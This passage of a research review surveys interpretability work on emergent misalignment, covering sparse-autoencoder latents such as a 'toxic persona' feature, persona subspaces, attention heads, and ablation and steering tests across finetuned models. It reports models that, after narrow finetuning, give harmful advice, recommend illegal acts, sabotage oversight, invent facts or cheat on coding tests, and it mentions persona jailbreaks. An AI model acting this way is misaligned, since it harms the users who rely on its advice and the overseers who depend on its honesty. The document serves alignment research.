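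The main assumption behind persona vectors is that a model uses the same representation when prompted to play a character as when finetuning has given it that character. This could be false, because the prompted model has instructions in its context and the finetuned model doesn't. The advantage of persona vectors is that they come from the model before finetuning, which is necessary for testing whether the representation already existed. Their main weakness is that the researcher has to name the trait in advance. If training on bad advice mostly made a model sarcastic, a vector for malice could miss much of the change.

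### OpenAI's search through 2.1 million latents

Comparing two models to find what differs inside them is known as model diffing. Wang and colleagues did this with their SAE, which does not require the researcher to choose a trait or contrast in advance. It approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ,

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the fixed direction of latent i, and aᵢ is how active that latent is at the current token. Only 64 of the 2.1 million latents can be active at any one token. This limit pushes the SAE to find directions that each describe something recurrent in the text.

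The team trained the SAE on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version not yet trained as a chat assistant. They used pretraining data, about 136 billion tokens of it, because they suspected that the representations responsible for broad generalisation form during pretraining. They then applied the same SAE, without retraining it, to the chat model before and after finetuning on bad advice.

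Next they ran both versions on the 44 questions of their misalignment test and averaged each latent's activity over all tokens except those in the system prompt. They subtracted the original model's average from the finetuned model's to get each latent's increase. They then averaged these increases over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and numbered the latents by rank, so latent #10 has the tenth-largest average increase.

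The team then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents to see which ones affected its behaviour. They added the latent's direction at every token, scaled to 0.4 times the typical size of an activation at that layer. They tested the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment at 15 strengths each, from 0.05 to 0.75. For each latent, they used the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, so that it couldn't score well merely because strong steering made the model incoherent.

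Ten latents remained. Steering GPT-4o towards them produced misalignment, and steering the misaligned models away from them reduced it. Their ranks range from 10 to 573, so the size of the increase was a poor guide to a latent's effect on behaviour. Without steering, the team would have had little reason to pick #573 out of hundreds.

The method assumes that a dictionary learned from the base model still describes the finetuned model. That is reasonable after a short finetuning run because the model changes relatively little. But a fixed dictionary can only show existing latents becoming more or less active. If finetuning created a new feature, the SAE would miss it or express it as a mixture of old latents.

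### The toxic persona and the sarcastic ones

Latent #10, the "toxic persona" latent, had the strongest effect on misalignment. Wang and colleagues based its name on several kinds of evidence. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In a public collection of chat conversations, it was most active on passages users had marked as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character when steered with the latent. For example, it proposed a religion built on control over other people's lives when asked to design one. The latent's direction is also close to the model's output vectors for words about killing, attacks and executions.

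The jailbreak evidence is the most quantitative. Persona jailbreaks tell the model to become an unrestricted character, while some others disguise a harmful request as something like historical research. The team had o3-mini identify the persona jailbreaks among 15,000 jailbreak prompts, then tested how well the latent's peak activity distinguished them from 15,000 ordinary instructions and from the other jailbreaks. The AUROC was 0.96 against ordinary instructions and 0.93 against other jailbreaks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak activates the latent more than a randomly chosen prompt of the other kind, so 0.5 would be chance. The 0.93 is the better reason to call #10 a persona feature, since a feature for harmful requests in general should not distinguish so well between kinds of jailbreak.

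The label is still an interpretation. Among the top pretraining examples the team printed, a passage in which two airmen joke about their attacks fits it well, but a sardonic history of Texas and a news report on awards for sexist remarks fit less clearly. The latent is also often most active on tokens that a reader wouldn't pick out as toxic. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that it tracks a property of a long stretch of text rather than particular words.

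Six of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm. Latent #89 is most active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, #31 on reported sarcasm and satire, and #55 on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. In chat data, all three activate on instructions to be a sarcastic assistant. Latents #340 ("what not to do"), #249 (understatement) and #269 (scathing reviews) are more loosely related to sarcasm. The remaining three are associated with conflict in fiction, miscellaneous narration and first-person stories. The directions of the ten latents are more similar to one another than those of random latents, but they are not duplicates.

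The reasoning written by some models provides independent support for the persona interpretation. Wang and colleagues trained versions of o3-mini with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, then read the reasoning the models wrote before answering. The models sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona or named well-known jailbreak characters, and did so on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct answers.

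The team also tested whether raising latent #10 would help a model fit the bad examples. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this latent, without any training, lowered the loss on every set of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. Finetuning on bad advice therefore directly favors strengthening the latent.

### Different data, different signatures

Models trained on different kinds of bad data misbehaved in different ways, which suggests that the training did more than strengthen #10. Wang and colleagues gave their models a broader set of tests and recorded each model's rate of misbehaviour in each category. The model trained on insecure code differed most from the others. It was less misaligned in every category and notably less likely to give false answers, but a larger share of its bad answers involved a desire for control or violations of privacy. Models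 trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Among these, models trained on subtle errors recommended fewer illegal acts than those trained on obvious ones.

The models also differed in how active each misalignment-related latent was, a pattern the team calls a model's latent signature. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm latents #31 and #55, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate #249, the understatement latent. The insecure-code model had the most unusual signature, as well as the most unusual behaviour.

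Steering linked some of these latents to particular behaviours. Steering with the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with latent #31 made it give false answers. Latent #55 had the strongest effect on satirical or absurd answers. It was also more active in the models trained on obvious errors, which gave more such answers, though this comparison used one training run per dataset. Steering with any single latent did not reproduce the behaviour profile of any finetuned model, which suggests that several features contribute in proportions that depend on the training data.

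### Latent #10 as an early warning

In OpenAI's main comparison, the change in #10 perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones. For the most relevant latents, activity on a single test question was enough to classify a model accurately. Questions from the misalignment test worked better than unrelated instructions. This is an in-sample result, because the classified models included those whose activations had determined the ranking. It shows that #10 rises consistently in this family of models, but not how well it would classify models from another lab or another kind of training.

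Latent #10 was not very active in the models that human-written data had made incoherent, which supports the view that they were damaged rather than malicious. It was more active in the GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests than in a non-cheating control, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models. It also stayed above its original level in the insecure-code model that the team had repaired with good health advice.

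Latent #10 can give early warning of misalignment. In models finetuned on a mix of correct and incorrect examples, its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, for both insecure code and subtly wrong health advice. The misalignment score was still zero at 5% and became positive only at higher proportions. The sarcasm latents were less useful for detecting bad data.

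Such a warning would be less useful if it were often a false alarm. In the code experiment, latent #10 rose at 5% bad data, but mild misalignment appeared only at 75%. A developer who rejected every model with a raised #10 would therefore reject many that pass the behavioural test. Rejecting them might still be sensible, because the cheating model also passed the test but was more deceptive than its control. To set a threshold, the developer would need to know how much #10 rises across a wide range of harmless finetunes.

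Wang and colleagues describe their experiment as a relatively easy auditing case. They knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and had questions that elicited it and a grader that could recognise it. These helped them rank latents by activity on the test questions and score the steered answers. They also had copies of the model from immediately before and after a short, narrow finetune, so the misaligned features were likely to be among the largest changes. An auditor looking for an unknown fault after months of varied training would have none of these advantages.

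The team ranked the latents again on 100 random examples from each finetuning dataset, this time without using the misalignment questions. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor who read descriptions of the top 100 latents would have found all four, but would have missed two of the ten latents, conflict in fiction and first-person narrative, which fell outside the top 1,000. The auditor would still need a behavioural test to find out which of the 100 mattered.

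The same method found different features in a preliminary study of the cheating model. The team ranked latents by their effect on tests for deception, sabotage of oversight and invented facts. A latent for descriptions of crimes had the strongest effect on sabotage, and one for characters deceiving each other had the second-strongest effect on false claims about tools. Steering with latent #10 increased sabotage and invented facts but not false claims about tools.

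### Features that the ranking missed

The original search considered only latents that became more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the 1,000 whose activation fell the most. Many of those that could realign the misaligned models relate to giving advice or answering questions. Activation fell most in latent #-1, which is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn and on explanatory web text that resembles ChatGPT's usual tone. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models.

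However, lowering these features in the original GPT-4o often had little effect. OpenAI concludes that the toxic and sarcastic features cause misalignment, while the assistant features protect against it. If so, finetuning on bad advice strengthens a bad persona and weakens the default assistant persona.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, addressed the problem that large changes in activity need not be causes. They used a single misaligned model and collected 35 pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, to the same prompts. For each latent, they estimated how much removing its unusual activity would raise the loss on an answer:

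δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d).

Here a is the activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the latent's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a. The estimate is large when the latent is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more probable. The researchers averaged δ over the prompt's tokens, then subtracted the aligned answer's value from the misaligned answer's value. The formula is a linear approximation, so they also checked the top 100 latents by steering.

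Compared with the 100 latents whose activity changed most, more of these 100 latents affected misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The strongest, which the researchers named "provocative", is most active on heated political argument, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53%. It was also the strongest latent in a second experiment, on a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. Features other than the toxic persona latent can therefore produce broad misalignment, and which one looks most important can depend on how researchers search.

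### The same search in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, carried out a search like OpenAI's on four open models, using publicly available SAEs. They finetuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and separately on good advice in the same fields. For each latent i, they computed

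Δᵢ = Zᵢ(misaligned) − Zᵢ(aligned),

where Z is the latent's average activity over the same 44 questions that OpenAI used. OpenAI had subtracted the activity of the original model. By subtracting that of a model trained on good advice, Vetter and colleagues removed changes that any finetuning on medicine or law would cause.

The bad advice produced misalignment rates between 16.7% and 35.0%, compared with at most 0.4% for the good advice. The team then read descriptions, mostly written by language models, of the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field. Most of these latents had no obvious connection with alignment and concerned things like conversation structure. Among the rest, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose in all four models, while those for refusal, crisis responses, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell. Both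 lists resemble what OpenAI found in GPT-4o.

Vetter and colleagues selected between 25 and 39 candidates per model and steered aligned models with them, again allowing at most 10% incoherent answers. About a fifth of the candidates induced misalignment. The strongest in each model were:

| Model | Strongest feature | Misalignment rate when steered | Highest rate after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
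| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful Jailbreak Persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Megalomaniacal Declarations | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic Praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian Strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The Gemma 3 feature is the closest match to OpenAI's toxic persona. It activates on attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" or uncensored mode. When steered with this feature, the model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes adding that they were hypothetical. In Gemma 2, steering with the three strongest features produced three kinds of bad answer to the same prompt: declarations of godlike power, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation.

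The 62% figure calls for some caution because it is the best result from several steering strengths, measured on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen for their striking answers. Also, 9.6% of the steered answers were incoherent, just under the limit. Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 features per model chosen at random from the same lists of features that had shifted most. These caused misalignment at an average rate of 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. This is good evidence that a feature's meaning matters as well as its increase in activity, but the reported comparison covers only Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, not Gemma 3, the model with the 62% result.

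As in GPT-4o, the size of a feature's increase did not predict its steering effect. A feature for sarcastic praise in Gemma 2 ranked fourth or fifth by increase in every field, but steering with it produced only 10.4% misalignment. Gemma 3's jailbreak persona feature ranked between 87th and 120th.

The team then tried to realign the misaligned models. Steering away from the feature for megalomaniacal declarations brought Gemma 2's misalignment rate below 1% in all three fields. Strengthening a suppressed feature for claims about the assistant's role lowered the rate of Llama's medical model from 22.9% to 1.7%. But the features that best induced misalignment were not always the best at removing it. Steering away from the jailbreak persona cut misalignment from 35.0% to 5.4% in Gemma 3's medical model, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% in its legal model. Another Gemma 3 feature, active on science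 fiction about AI and space colonies, induced just 4.4% misalignment but reduced the legal model's rate to 8.8%. The legal model seems to depend less on the jailbreak persona than the medical model does, which fits OpenAI's finding that different data produce different signatures.

Vetter and colleagues also traced these features to web documents with similar content, which gives some evidence of where the features came from. Like OpenAI's, their SAEs use a fixed dictionary, which cannot reveal a feature that finetuning creates. A crosscoder avoids this limitation by learning one dictionary from two models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) applied a version of this method to models trained on narrowly misaligned data and found a latent that controlled misalignment across three training tasks. Steering the original model with the same latent made it misbehave too, so its later layers could already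 turn this direction into bad behaviour, even if the model never used it before finetuning. Steering away from the latent in the finetuned models had a weaker effect.

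## Comparing representations across finetuned models

If different kinds of narrow training strengthen the same feature, models finetuned on medical advice, financial advice and insecure code should have similar internal representations, and an intervention that works on one should work on the others. Researchers have largely found this for models trained on different kinds of bad advice. Models trained on insecure code fit this pattern much less well. In two studies, removing an insecure-code model's misalignment direction from a medical-advice model did not make it behave better.

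### What "the same representation" can mean

The simplest way to compare two models is to measure the cosine similarity between their misalignment directions. But a single direction per model may not capture all the changes that finetuning makes. Suppose finetuning changes each model along two perpendicular directions, only one of which the models share. The cosine between their overall directions could then be close to 0 or close to 1, depending on how much of each model's change is along the shared direction.

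Comparing subspaces avoids this problem. If u₁, …, uₖ and v₁, …, vₖ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, their overlap is

(1/k) Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)²,

which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the example above it is 1/2, however strongly each model uses the common direction. The formula squares the cosines, so two single directions with a cosine of 0.8 have an overlap of only 0.64.

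Two models can also share components, meaning that the same attention heads or weights produce the misbehaviour in both. This is separate from whether their directions agree, because the models could produce the same direction through different heads, and the same head could do different things in each.

Testing whether an intervention transfers between models measures the effect on behaviour most directly. For example, a researcher might take a direction found in the medical model, ablate it from the financial model's activations, and count the misaligned answers. This test needs careful controls because almost any large disturbance can change a model's behaviour.

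### How much similarity to expect by chance

The cosine between a fixed unit vector and a random one in d dimensions has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.014 for d = 5,120. This is because the squares of the random vector's components add up to 1, so by symmetry the expected square of its component along the fixed vector is 1/d. For random subspaces with k dimensions, the expected overlap is k/d, or about 0.0008 when k is 4.

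The cosine expected by chance is so low that even very weak relationships exceed it. Nadaf notes that Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a cosine of 0.04 between a misalignment direction and the update made by a rank-1 adapter. That is almost three times the typical chance value, but for most purposes the two directions are still nearly perpendicular.

Random vectors are also a poor stand-in for changes in a real model, whose activations vary far more along some directions than others. Two unrelated changes can look alike because both lean towards the high-variance directions. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. The changes (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, a kind of rescaling called whitening, turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.

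Nadaf built a more realistic baseline by attaching random LoRA adapters to the model, matched to the real ones, and measuring how similarly they shifted its activations. The similarity index was 0.11, about eight times the value for random vectors. Models finetuned on good advice would be an even stricter baseline. They would share the subject matter and question-and-answer format with the misaligned models, so any further similarity among the misaligned models would have to come from the advice being bad.

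### Agreement among models trained on bad advice

The convergence claim comes from Soligo and colleagues' 2025 paper. According to Nadaf, they finetuned one checkpoint on different narrow datasets and compared the resulting misalignment directions layer by layer. The cosine similarities were above 0.8 in all but four layers. They then took the direction from layer 24 of one test model and ablated it at every layer, which cut the misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating it only at layer 24 cut the rate to 4%.

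Ablating the same direction also removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two test models trained on other data and with other adapter settings. This transfer is stronger evidence of a shared representation than the cosine similarities, since two directions could be similar because both encode a feature of style that has no effect on behaviour. Soligo and colleagues cautioned that the success of a single direction does not rule out a more complex, multidimensional representation.

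Comparisons of weights give similar evidence. According to Nadaf, Arturi and colleagues (2025) found that finetunes on different narrow tasks change overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights, although adapters trained on ordinary tasks overlap too.

Nadaf measured convergence again in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using the three adapters that Turner's team had published for medical, financial and sports advice. He computed how each adapter shifts the model's activations, removed one common direction from all three shifts, and measured how closely the remainders aligned. The alignment index was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.94 across 24 layers), compared with 0.11 for the random adapters. Removing the common direction hardly changed the index for the real adapters but lowered it from 0.16 to 0.11 for the random ones.

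The gap between 0.90 and 0.11 is too large to be chance, so training did make the three models alike, but the gap does not show how much of the similarity comes from the advice being bad. Unlike the random adapters, all three trained ones had learned to respond to requests for advice, using answers that language models wrote for a single project. Adapters trained on good advice in the same three fields might also score well above 0.11.

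Nadaf also used the log-probability margin to test whether training in one field affects another. Training on financial advice raised the margin on medical questions by 51 nats (units of natural logarithm), but training on medical advice raised it on financial questions by only 11. He left out the sports model because he had too few sports questions to confirm that it was misaligned in its own field, so the result covers only one pair of fields. In a separate experiment, a mixture of harmless training data raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115 nats, compared with 128 for a matching mixture of bad data. Much of the change in this measure therefore has little to do with bad advice.

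### Three attention heads in three models

Models with similar directions may also rely on the same components. Haseeb and Tahir found that three attention heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, ranked in the top five in all three of their finetunes. If the rankings were unrelated, three lists of five drawn from 368 heads would share about 0.001 heads on average. Each pair of models also shared seven of its top ten heads, and the full rankings had correlations between 0.46 and 0.60.

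Transplanting a finetune's top five attention heads together into the original model reproduced roughly half of the internal shift towards the misalignment direction for the financial and sports models, and about a fifth for the medical model. A random set of heads from the same layers reproduced 5% or less.

The reverse replacement, of each misaligned model's own top five heads with the original model's, lowered misalignment in all three:

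| Test model | Misalignment rate | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced | Advantage over random, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 10.6 (1.7 to 20.2) |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 42.8 (31.9 to 53.9) |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 31.5 (19.7 to 44.7) |

The random column averages ten sets of heads, and the chosen heads did better than each of them in all three models. The answers did not become less coherent, and scores on a small mathematics test changed by at most one question out of 30. In the control model trained on good medical advice, replacing the five heads chosen for the medical model barely changed the preference between misaligned and aligned answers, as expected if these heads matter for misalignment in particular.

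Finding the same heads in each ranking does not show that they do the same job, so Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model to another. Using S, the per-token log-probability margin, they computed the share of the receiving model's own effect that the donor's heads restored:

R = (S with donor's heads − S with original model's heads) / (S with its own heads − S with original model's heads).

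For example, the financial model's average margin was 0.013 with its own heads and −0.107 with the original model's. With the medical model's heads it was −0.037, which restored about 0.070 of the lost 0.120. The fraction restored, computed for each prompt and then averaged, was 0.59. For the other five transfers, this average was between 0.83 and 1.19, where 1 means that the donor's heads work as well as the model's own. The donor's heads moved the margin in the expected direction on every prompt where the fraction could be computed reliably.

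The three models therefore seem to use these heads in much the same way, but some of the evidence is weak. The replacement and transfer tests used the same nine prompts, and the transfer test measured preferences between fixed answers, all generated by the medical model. Haseeb and Tahir trained each model only once, from one checkpoint. They also did not use the good-advice model as a donor. Its heads might have restored part of the effect too, which would mean that some of the apparent interchangeability is a general result of finetuning on advice.

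### Insecure code does not fit

Nadaf's index and Haseeb and Tahir's heads both come from Turner's three advice datasets. Li and colleagues tested whether the convergence claim holds for a different kind of training data. They trained Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and insecure code. The cosine similarity between the medical and financial directions averaged 0.77 across layers, close to what Soligo and colleagues had found. Between the medical and insecure-code directions, it averaged −0.04 and did not exceed 0.02 at any layer. Between the financial and insecure-code directions, it averaged 0.18.

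Li and colleagues then tried to repair the medical model by ablation. Without intervention, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Ablating the model's own direction at layer 32 lowered the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

Removing a shared misalignment direction should have lowered the rate, whichever model the direction came from. It is less clear why the rate rose. The insecure-code direction might overlap with something that limited the medical model's misbehaviour, such as a tendency to give cautious answers. Or the Olmo model might become less aligned when almost any direction is removed at that layer. Li and colleagues did not test the removal of a random direction, which would have separated these possibilities. In either case, the result is evidence against a single misalignment direction shared by all misaligned finetunes of a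 checkpoint.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Qwen2.5-32B in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They extracted misalignment directions from models trained on insecure code and on medical, financial and sports advice, then whitened the directions and compared them. The cosine was 0.27 between insecure code and medical advice, and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other five pairs. All six were above the level for an unrelated direction. Drake and Eberstadt describe this as a partly shared subspace in which each dataset has a largely separate direction.

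Poor measurement does not explain these low values. When Drake and Eberstadt split their data in half and estimated each direction twice, the two estimates agreed at about 0.98. When they repeated the insecure-code training with different random seeds, the directions had pairwise cosines between 0.75 and 0.84, so two models trained on the same data are far more alike than two trained on different data.

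Whitening lowered the cosine between financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that much of the original similarity came from the uneven variance of the activations. That conclusion may be too strict, because a model could express misalignment along a high-variance direction, and whitening would then hide a real similarity. Whitening also lowered the cosine between the misalignment directions of the base and chat versions of the model from 0.80 to 0.31, although one would expect those two directions to represent much the same thing.

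Their ablation test does not depend on how similarity is measured. In a medical model with a misalignment rate of 21.4%, ablating the model's own direction lowered the rate to 9.8%. Ablating a random direction left it at about 22%, and ablating the insecure-code direction did not remove the misbehaviour either. Li and colleagues and Drake and Eberstadt thus found the same failure of transfer in two model families.

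### Format or content

Insecure code differs from bad medical advice in both content and format, since the answers are programs instead of prose. Li and colleagues separated format from content by rewriting data from one format in the other. For example, they rewrote chat answers expressing unpopular aesthetic preferences as code. In one of the rewritten examples, a user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns a sentence about out-of-tune recorder solos.

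They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the original and rewritten data and compared each misalignment direction with that of the model trained on ordinary bad medical advice:

| Content of the training data | Prose format | Code format |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 1 (the same model) | 0.46 |
| Unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Format clearly matters. Putting the same medical content into code lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.46, while replacing it with harmless prose opinions about music and art lowers it only to 0.80. Content matters too, because both datasets in the right-hand column are in code format, yet the one with medical content is much closer to the original medical model.

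The 0.80 for aesthetic preferences also complicates a strong version of the convergence claim. Even harmless bad taste may lead a model to the same bad character, or the directions may partly represent something common to models trained on conversational data, whether or not the data are bad.

Some of the effect of format may be indirect. Li and colleagues found that moving data from prose to code lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. A lower rate leaves fewer misaligned answers from which to estimate a direction. Models trained on code also tend to answer ordinary questions with code, so the average difference between their misaligned and aligned answers may partly reflect the difference between code and prose.

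Drake and Eberstadt's results are hard to explain by format alone. The directions for insecure code and medical advice had the highest cosine similarity of any pair. If format explained the similarities, the medical, financial and sports directions should have been closer to each other than to insecure code, because all three datasets consist of advice in prose. The insecure-code direction also came from a LoRA adapter, while the other three came from models in which Drake and Eberstadt had trained every weight, and this too should have made insecure code less similar to the rest.

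Models trained on prose advice may agree mainly along a few high-variance directions, which would fit both studies. These directions would dominate Li and colleagues' raw cosines, while whitening would remove most of their influence from Drake and Eberstadt's. However, ablating Soligo and colleagues' direction removed most of the misalignment from models trained on other data, which would be hard to explain if the shared directions represented only the style of the answers. At least part of what the advice models share must therefore affect their behaviour.

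A more direct test would be to train a model on the flaws from the insecure-code data, rewritten as prose advice, and compare its direction with the medical direction. Li and colleagues have already made such a dataset. If format causes the split, the two directions should be close.

### Agreement beyond one checkpoint

All the cosine similarities above compare finetunes that share a starting point, or at least a pretraining run, so they are not evidence of universality. A separately pretrained model might become misaligned in a different way.

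Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5 checkpoint and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. They used a second model because the base model that supplied the direction became incoherent when they steered it. They tested directions from three training runs; a fourth run produced too few misaligned answers to define one. With these directions, the receiving model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a larger test with one of the directions, the rate was 3.55%. A sentiment direction scaled to the same length produced only 0.38%, so the effect is small but specific.

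Different model families have no common axes, so Vetter and colleagues could compare features across them only by meaning. Between 7% and 27% of the features changed in activity, and the same kinds, such as jailbreak and sarcasm features, became more active in all four of their models. This suggests that separately trained models become misaligned in broadly similar ways. But the researchers sorted the features by hand into broad categories, and two features correctly labeled "sarcasm" may do quite different things.

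Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tried to transfer activation directions between model families. He finetuned four small models, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on insecure code. Each model's direction is its average activation over 115 prompts after finetuning minus the original model's average. He then used ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) to fit a linear map W that predicts the target model's activations from the source model's on the same prompts. The transferred direction is v_target = v_source W.

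Syed measured the outcome by using a text-matching rule to count answers that contained unrequested code or insecure programming patterns. Such answers are a common side effect of training on insecure code, but a model can add code to its answers without malice. His results are therefore more about this side effect than about emergent misalignment itself.

Subtracting each model's own direction lowered the count by 21 to 51 answers out of 115. Syed compared this with the effect of subtracting random directions, directions perpendicular to the real one, and directions from the wrong layer, and required each control to have less than half the real direction's effect. The Qwen, Llama and Ministral directions passed. Gemma's direction failed against one random direction but passed against three others.

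Six of the 12 possible transfers between families also lowered the count, by 13 to 46 answers, but none passed all the controls. In each case, a random direction had at least half the effect of the transferred one, so the improvement probably came from disturbing the target model at a sensitive layer. Without those controls, the 46-answer reduction in the Qwen-to-Llama transfer would have looked like strong evidence of a universal representation.

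The failure does not show that the families represent misalignment differently. Syed fitted each map on only 115 prompts, although the activation vectors have more than a thousand entries, and the relationship between two models' activations may not be linear. His models also had at most 3 billion parameters, and training on insecure code produces little emergent misalignment in many open models of that size. A fairer test would use larger models trained on bad advice, count answers that a judge scores as misaligned, and keep Syed's controls.

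## Testing whether the representation causes the misbehaviour

Researchers have to intervene on a shared representation to show that it causes broad misalignment. If it is a cause, removing it throughout finetuning should prevent the misalignment, and adding it to a model not finetuned on bad data should make that model misbehave.

Both tests need a matched random control. A model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap, and removing almost any set of directions does some damage. The control for removal is therefore a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, and the control for addition is a random vector of the same length.

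OpenAI and Soligo et al. both used misaligned models to find the representations they steered or ablated. Nadaf instead extracted a subspace from a chat model before any narrow finetuning, so the finetuning cannot have created it.

### Extracting a subspace from the untouched model

Nadaf used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with no adapter loaded, and 12 user prompts in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code). The model first answered each prompt under a neutral system prompt that asked for a direct, concise reply. Nadaf then fed each answer back to the model twice, with a different system prompt each time. One described the speaker as, for instance, "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and the other described a cautious and helpful writer.

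The answer's tokens were identical in both passes, so any difference in their activations must come from the system prompt. But this doesn't show that the model would act on the description, and the difference may include traces of the prompt's own words as well as a representation of the writer's character.

At each of 24 middle layers, Nadaf averaged the activations over the answer and subtracted the "careful" average from the "reckless" one. This gave 288 difference vectors per domain. The four perpendicular directions that best captured these vectors form that domain's persona subspace.

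The subspaces from the four domains have an average overlap of 0.513 out of 1, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces. Even the least similar pair, medicine and code, has an overlap of 0.479. Before finetuning, the model therefore represents a reckless writer of code much as it represents a reckless writer of medical advice, although models finetuned on these two kinds of data often have quite different misalignment directions.

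Random subspaces are a weak baseline. Nadaf repeated the extraction with pairs of system prompts that differed in style, such as formal and casual, and with pairs that differed in topic. The overlap across domains was 0.801 for the style subspaces and 0.455 for the topic subspaces. A formal tone looks much the same in medicine and in code, so high overlap across domains is not by itself evidence that a subspace represents bad character.

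Nadaf therefore asked whether the persona subspace was just part of the style subspace. He combined the four domains into one eight-dimensional core for each type of contrast, then compared the cores. The persona core overlapped the style core by 0.182 and the topic core by 0.097, both below the 0.30 limit he had set in advance. This means about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. The overlap with style is still more than 100 times chance, as one would expect if the model associates recklessness with a somewhat different way of writing. Different style prompts might also have captured more of the persona core.

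### Removing the subspace during finetuning

For the interventions, Nadaf extracted a separate persona subspace of up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. He saved these subspaces before training any of the models he would test. He then finetuned the model on risky financial advice and, at every token and every training step, replaced the activation vector x at those layers with

x′ = x − QQᵀx,

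where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. This sets the activation's component in the subspace to zero. It also stops the training signal from passing back through the removed directions, so earlier layers receive no pressure to use them.

Nadaf switched the projection off before testing the finished model. Nothing blocked the subspace while the model wrote its answers, so any improvement must come from what the weights had learned.

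Ordinary finetuning produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, averaged over 83 questions and three training runs (95% interval 21.3% to 34.6%). Removing the persona subspace during training lowered the rate to 0.0% over 2,100 answers, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Answers also became more coherent when the persona subspace was removed, so the 0.0% rate does not come from a broken model whose answers failed the coherence test.

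The result also held under two variations, each with a single training run. With extreme-sports data, removal lowered the rate from 25.9% to 0.0%. With a second pass through the financial data, the rate was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% for ordinary finetuning of the same length.

The random control is weaker than these figures suggest. It matches the persona subspace in number of dimensions but not in how much of the activation they carry. A random four-dimensional subspace holds about 0.08% of an activation's squared length on average, while the persona subspace holds a much larger share, so removing the persona subspace disturbs the model more. Nadaf did not test removing a different subspace that carries as much of the activation. He also used the same random subspace in all three training runs. The experiment shows that removing four dimensions does not always prevent misalignment, but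 removing another heavily used subspace might also have prevented it.

### What else the removal took away

Nadaf had required that the model's narrow behaviour change by no more than five percentage points. After ordinary finetuning, the model gave bad advice in 90.2% of its scored answers to financial questions. After finetuning with the persona subspace removed, it gave none.

This makes the main result harder to interpret. The shared-feature hypothesis is meant to explain why a narrow lesson spreads, but the finished model showed no sign of the narrow lesson either. Reckless financial advice may itself be an expression of the bad character, in which case anything that removes the character would also remove the advice. Or the projection may have removed the model's ability to represent any unusual character. Nadaf had a set of questions that could have tested this second explanation by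 asking for villains' dialogue and similar material, but he did not use them on these models.

His evaluation method allows a third explanation. The model may have learned to give bad advice while its activations lacked the persona component, and may have stopped giving it when that component returned at test time. Scoring the finetuned model on financial questions with the projection still applied would help rule this out.

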